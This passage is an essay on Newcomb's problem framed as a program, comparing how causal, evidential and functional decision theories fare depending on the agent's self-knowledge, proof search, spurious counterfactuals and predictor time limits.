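Carlsmith has another reason to doubt that this uncertainty can save CDT. Two copies may know exactly which one they are, because one has a blue hat and the other a red one, or because someone changed one copy's goals. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices are closely enough correlated and the gains are large enough. Cooper and colleagues recognise the difficulty in a case where the twins wear shoes of different colours. If each twin considers only positions that fit what she sees, CDT may not endorse the best policy. So they allow beliefs that give some credence to being someone with different observations. A twin who sees that her shoes are blue would then have to consider that she might be the one in red. This produces the right policy, but it is hard to see this as a belief about where you are.

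Neal accepts that the argument applies only when the predictor simulates the agent. Against a category predictor, the agent couldn't be a simulation, and he thinks two-boxing is the right answer there, so CDT doesn't need rescuing. Carlsmith would still one-box in many of those cases. He imagines practising with play money until he has learned that the opaque box is full every time he takes only that one. By then, he says, one-boxing seems right to him without any thought of being a simulation. He admits that this works best with a very detailed predictor, since people may choose oddly when they practise with nothing at stake.

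If CDT and EDT both recommend one box when the predictor simulates you, that case can't show which theory is right. Neal uses this against a common argument for EDT, based on the obvious appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only simulation can predict that well, the intuition supports CDT just as much. A follower of EDT can reply that 90% accuracy is enough to make one-boxing attractive, but then has to defend one-boxing when the predictor merely knows what people like you tend to do.

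In the two-call program, the theories disagree only if the agent knows it is in the second call. A CDT agent that maximizes its total payout and always knows which call it is in returns "one" from the first and "both" from the second. It collects $1,001,000, and the predictor is wrong. If the agent never knows which call it is in, it returns "one" both times and collects $1,000,000. To make this agent leave with $1,000, as two-boxers do in Nozick's story, the predictor has to find out what the second call will do without giving the first call a choice that affects the payout.

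## What the agent knows about its own code

The predictor can predict the agent's choice by studying its code without running it. But the agent may be able to study the same code, and perhaps the predictor's code too. `world()` determines what the agent gets for each answer, but not how much the agent can learn about its own workings while it is choosing. An agent that learns a lot about itself can end up with less money than one that learns nothing.

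### An agent that can't read any code

Suppose `agent()` contains a description of the boxes and of the predictor's record, but no source code. This agent knows about as much as Nozick's chooser, and can be just as unsure what it will return. If it believes it is the real chooser rather than the predictor's run of the code, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in the original problem.

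Isaac Levi doubted that a deliberating agent can coherently assign probabilities to its own choice. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, quotes Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Even if Levi is right, his point matters little here, because EDT needs only the probability of a full box *given* each act, and CDT prefers two-boxing by $1,000 whatever the agent expects to choose.

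FDT requires a bit more self-knowledge. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an agent following FDT is certain that it does, and hold this fixed under every supposition. An agent that can't read its code might doubt that it follows FDT, but that doubt alone wouldn't change FDT's advice in the two-call program. If the agent follows some other theory, supposing that FDT returns "one" changes neither call, so its payoff stays the same. If q is the probability that it follows FDT, the expected payoff of one-boxing is $999,000q higher.

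### An agent that can prove what it will do

Slepnev's agent has the source code of both the world and itself. It still doesn't automatically know what it will return, because the usual way to find out what a program returns is to run it, and the agent is already doing that by deliberating. But if it proves that it will return "one" before it has finished comparing the options, it still needs a value for returning "both", which it now knows is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of "what if" a *counterpossible*, and argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of counterpossibles.

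Without such an account, an agent can prove something misleading about an act and then never take it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes a world that pays 5 for one act and 10 for the other. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this act, I get this much", and takes the act with the highest proven amount. It should obviously take the 10. But it can reason as follows:

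1. Suppose there is a proof that I take the 5.
2. I take only one of them, so there is also a proof that I don't take the 10.
3. There is then a proof that if I take the 10, I get 0, because an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false.
4. I will find that proof before any other proof about the 10. I will then compare 5 with 0 and take the 5.

So if there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, it takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. The agent can therefore drop the supposition in step 1 and prove that it takes the 5. It then takes the 5, and every step of its reasoning was valid.

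Slepnev argued that false "if" parts do no harm, because an agent that overrated an act would take it and make arithmetic contradict itself. That argument doesn't cover acts that the agent rates too low. The agent doesn't take such an act, so the low rating remains true as an if-then statement because its "if" part is false. The forum entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines the problem as evaluations that are too low and that the agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling.

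Step 4 requires the agent to know the order in which it searches for proofs. Benson-Tilsen analyzes an agent that knows this order and has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement is provable. For each act, the agent tests the possible amounts in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove. With two acts and no ties, it takes the worse act exactly when the first amount it tests for the better act is lower than both the worse act's true payoff and the first amount it tests for the worse act.

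This result also applies to `world()`, which pays $1,000,000 for "one" and $1,000 for "both". If the agent tests $1,000 first for "both" and $0 first for "one", it returns "both" and gets $1,000. If it tests $0 first for "both" and $1,000 first for "one", it returns "one" and gets the million, although it has wrongly recorded that two-boxing pays nothing. The agent that two-boxes here doesn't support CDT, because its choice results only from the order in which it tested the payoffs.

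Vladimir_Nesov proposed a fix called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some act, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that act. Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof can exist, so the agent never has the premise it needs for a misleading proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that, in his model, only this strategy or its equivalent (testing the highest possible amount first for every act) guarantees the best result when you don't know the payoffs in advance. He isn't wholly satisfied with it, since the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

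Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have the same trouble. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers agents whose probabilities for mathematical statements come from a market of simulated traders. A trader can bet on what would happen if the agent took an act, and the bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take it. A trader who makes an act look bad enough that the agent avoids it therefore never loses money and can do the same next time.

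One attempted fix is *epsilon exploration*, in which the agent occasionally acts at random to test every act. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on where the random numbers come from. Suppose the agent normally returns "one" but returns "both" once in a thousand times. If each call draws its own random number, the first call has almost always returned "one" when the second returns "both". Two-boxing then averages $1,000,000 and one-boxing averages $999,000, the same $1,000 advantage that two-boxing has under CDT, and the agent learns the values in `change_act`. If both calls use the same random number, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and the agent learns the values in `change_function`.

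### Whether advice to a deterministic agent is idle

If the code already determines what the agent will do, asking what it should do may seem to have little point. Mackie made this objection about people whose character already fixes their choice, since advice could not affect that choice.

The usual reply is that the agent's deliberation determines its choice. Drescher's example is someone deciding whether to cross a street in a deterministic universe. Whether they cross is already determined, but they cross only if their reasoning indicates that it is safe, so it would be foolish to stop reasoning just because the outcome is settled.

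One agent's code is a single instruction to return "one". Another's works out the totals in `change_function` and returns the answer with the higher total. Both return "one" in `world()`, and could not have returned anything else. But if you raise the amount in the transparent box to $2,000,000, the second agent switches to "both", while the first still returns "one". Mackie's objection is right about the first agent, which no reason could have affected, but wrong about the second, because its comparison of the totals determines its answer.

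Mackie has a better case about advice that arrives late. `agent()` takes no input, so you can advise it only by writing the advice into its code beforehand, where it reaches both calls. A note passed only to the second call is an input that the first call didn't have, so either the note makes no difference or the prediction is wrong. The agent also can't fool the predictor by seeming set on taking only the closed box and then taking both at the last minute, which Mackie thought was the best character to have against a predictor that people can fool. It would also switch in the first call, so the predictor would leave the box empty.

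### An agent that can run the predictor

The agent may also have the predictor's code and enough computing power to run it. Drescher posed a problem of this kind, now known as "agent simulates predictor". Its predictor doesn't run the agent in detail. It relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute. The agent can run the predictor in full, so it finds out the forecast before choosing:

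```
def agent():
    forecast = predictor()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if forecast == "one" else 0
    return "both" if opaque_box + 1000 > opaque_box else "one"
```

Once the agent has calculated the forecast, it assigns that forecast a probability of 1 whichever act it considers. It therefore treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The predictor can tell without running the code that the agent returns "both" whatever the forecast, because `opaque_box + 1000` is always greater than `opaque_box`. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent then runs the predictor, learns that the box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

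The prediction is correct, and both parties have reasoned well by their own standards. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, EDT because an act is no evidence about a forecast that the agent already knows. UDT was supposed to one-box against accurate predictors, but an agent following it two-boxes here too. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor, and knew only that it was reliable, would take one box and get the million, which is $999,000 more than the stronger agent gets.

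The events in the problem are consistent, since the forecast matches the choice. Some readers still think that the problem contradicts itself, because the predictor is assumed to foresee the agent's choice, while the agent assumes that the forecast would be the same whatever it chose. The agent's assumption is the doubtful one. A digit of pi that the agent has calculated should clearly stay fixed when the agent imagines choosing differently. One-boxers can deny that calculating a forecast of its own choice is enough reason for the agent to hold that fixed too, while two-boxers will see no reason to treat the forecast differently from the digit.

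An agent that runs the predictor can still get the million if its last line is `return forecast`. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it can prove that the agent returns "one", and has an oracle that tells it whether a proof exists. If there is a proof that the agent returns "one", the predictor forecasts "one", and the agent returns it. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why the other agent missed the 10, such a proof therefore exists, so the box is full. But the agent knows the million is in the box and still leaves the $1,000, so a causal decision theorist will object to it as they object to one-boxing with transparent boxes.

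Two formal models show that extra computing power isn't the whole explanation. In Slepnev's model, the predictor reasons from the standard axioms of set theory but checks only proofs up to a certain length. The agent reasons only from the axioms of arithmetic but has enough time to repeat the predictor's entire search. The agent two-boxes, and the predictor foresees this.

If you swap the roles, the agent reasons from set theory with limited time, and the predictor reasons from arithmetic with as much time as it needs. Set theory can prove that every theorem of arithmetic is true. The agent can therefore prove, without calculating the forecast, that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent one-boxes. It one-boxes, and the predictor, which can trace the agent's whole run, fills the box.

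So the agent does well if, before it learns the prediction, it can show that the predictor will be right. Two-boxing is arguably correct in Slepnev's model, because the agent can't even prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the agent proves that one-boxing pays $0 and fails to prove that it pays $1,000,000, which looks very much like the misleading proof about the 10.

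### When each runs the other

If the predictor works by running the agent, an agent that starts by running the predictor never finishes. This includes an agent that runs the predictor in order to do the opposite of its forecast. Suppose such an agent did finish. It ran the predictor in full, so the predictor took fewer steps than the agent. But the predictor also ran the agent in full, so the agent took fewer steps than the predictor, which is a contradiction.

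A predictor can avoid this by being beyond the agent's power to run. It could also be allowed to run forever on some agents, but then it would never get round to offering them the boxes. The simplest solution is to limit the number of steps. Suppose that the predictor runs the agent for at most N steps, and forecasts two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished by then:

| What the agent does | Forecast | What the agent gets |
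|---|---|---|
| Runs the predictor to the end, then takes both boxes | "both" | $1,000 |
| Stops running the predictor well before N steps, then returns "one" | "one" | $1,000,000 |
| Stops running the predictor well before N steps, then returns "both" | "both" | $1,000 |

An agent that tries to run the predictor to the end is still running when the predictor stops simulating it, so the predictor treats it as a two-boxer. After the prediction, the real agent has no time limit, so it finishes the run and learns that the box is empty. An agent that stops running the predictor early lets the predictor finish, and if it then returns "one", it gets the million.

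An agent consisting of the instruction to return "one" also gets the million, in a single step. It is much harder to write a general-purpose agent that works out from the source code, within N steps, that it should one-box. Whether that is possible depends on how briefly N can be written. If N is a random number with a million digits and no shorter description, the predictor's code has to contain all the digits. Any proof about the world has to quote the predictor's code, so the proof is more than a million characters long. There are more than N strings of that length, so an agent that searches through them one by one takes more than N steps, and the predictor stops running it before it reaches an answer.

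If the time limit N is enormous but has a short definition, such as ten raised to the power of ten several times over, the proof that the agent should one-box can also be short. The agent can then find the proof long before the limit, provided it keeps track of its own running time, because the predictor is right about it only if it finishes in time. An agent with an oracle finishes in time if N is sufficiently large, because the oracle answers immediately. A time limit therefore guarantees that the predictor finishes, but the agent may still be unable to work out in time that it should one-box.

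### Newcomb's problem as a paradox of self-reference

Slezak thinks the search for the right choice is misguided, because there isn't one. In his view, the predictor is a device for playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against yourself, and the problem has the same structure as the Liar paradox, "This sentence is false." As he sets it out, I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts whatever I choose, so I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. Slezak draws on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who came to think that Newcomb's problem wasn't a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's endlessly rising staircase.

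No correct predictor can exist for an agent that calls `predictor()` and does the opposite, much as no consistent truth value exists for the Liar. But Newcomb's problem gives you no reason to always do the opposite of what the predictor expects. If it expects one-boxing, you would want to take both boxes, and if it expects two-boxing, you would still take both, because $1,000 is better than nothing. So an agent that knows the forecast and wants the most money has a consistent outcome, in which the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. This outcome is disappointing but not paradoxical, and `world()` runs to completion.

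Slezak also says that the link between prediction and choice has to remain occult, and he criticizes people who look for a common cause. He argues that if a scanner reads an earlier brain state, there is a gap in which your decision might depart from it, and that only the decision itself is certain to match the decision. The two-call program has no such gap, because the same deterministic code runs both times. So, at least for a program, an accurate prediction can come before the choice without anything occult or any influence backwards in time.

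Slezak proposes an experiment that he thinks would present a person with the same choice. Electrical activity in the brain begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, so electrodes could detect it and fill or empty the box just before the person consciously chooses. CDT's recommendation depends on whether that activity is part of the decision. If it is, the decision causes the box to be filled, as in the one-call program, and CDT recommends one box. If the activity merely comes before a separate conscious decision, CDT and its rivals still disagree.

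Slezak is still right that using a prediction of your own choice in your deliberation can spoil the deliberation. The agent that proves it will take the 5 and the agent that runs its predictor both use such a prediction. thiagovscoelho advises anyone who believes they are in Newcomb's problem to revise their beliefs until they no longer think so. That advice may suit a person who has only heard a stranger's story about a reliable predictor, but an agent that can read `world()` and has good reason to trust it would be replacing a true belief with a false one.

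### What a program version has to specify

A program version that includes only the two calls and the payoffs supports a verdict about what an agent will do only if you add some assumptions about the agent's self-knowledge:

1. *Which source code the agent can read.* An agent without the text of `world()` needs some other reason to believe that the prediction matches its choice, such as the predictor's record.
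2. *What the agent does if it can prove that it won't take an act.* You have to give the order in which it searches for proofs, or a rule such as playing chicken. Otherwise, its value for that act could be almost anything.
3. *Whether the agent can calculate the forecast before it chooses.* If it can, you also have to say whether it holds the forecast fixed when it considers the other act.
4. *How long each party can run.* This includes what the predictor forecasts when its time runs out, since that determines what happens to every agent that thinks for too long.

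The problem description also has to include whether the agent can tell which call it is, because CDT's advice depends on this. Given these details, two agents that both look for the best provable result can face the same `world()` and leave with different amounts, one with $1,000,000 and the other with $1,000. The difference between the agents need not involve causal or evidential reasoning.
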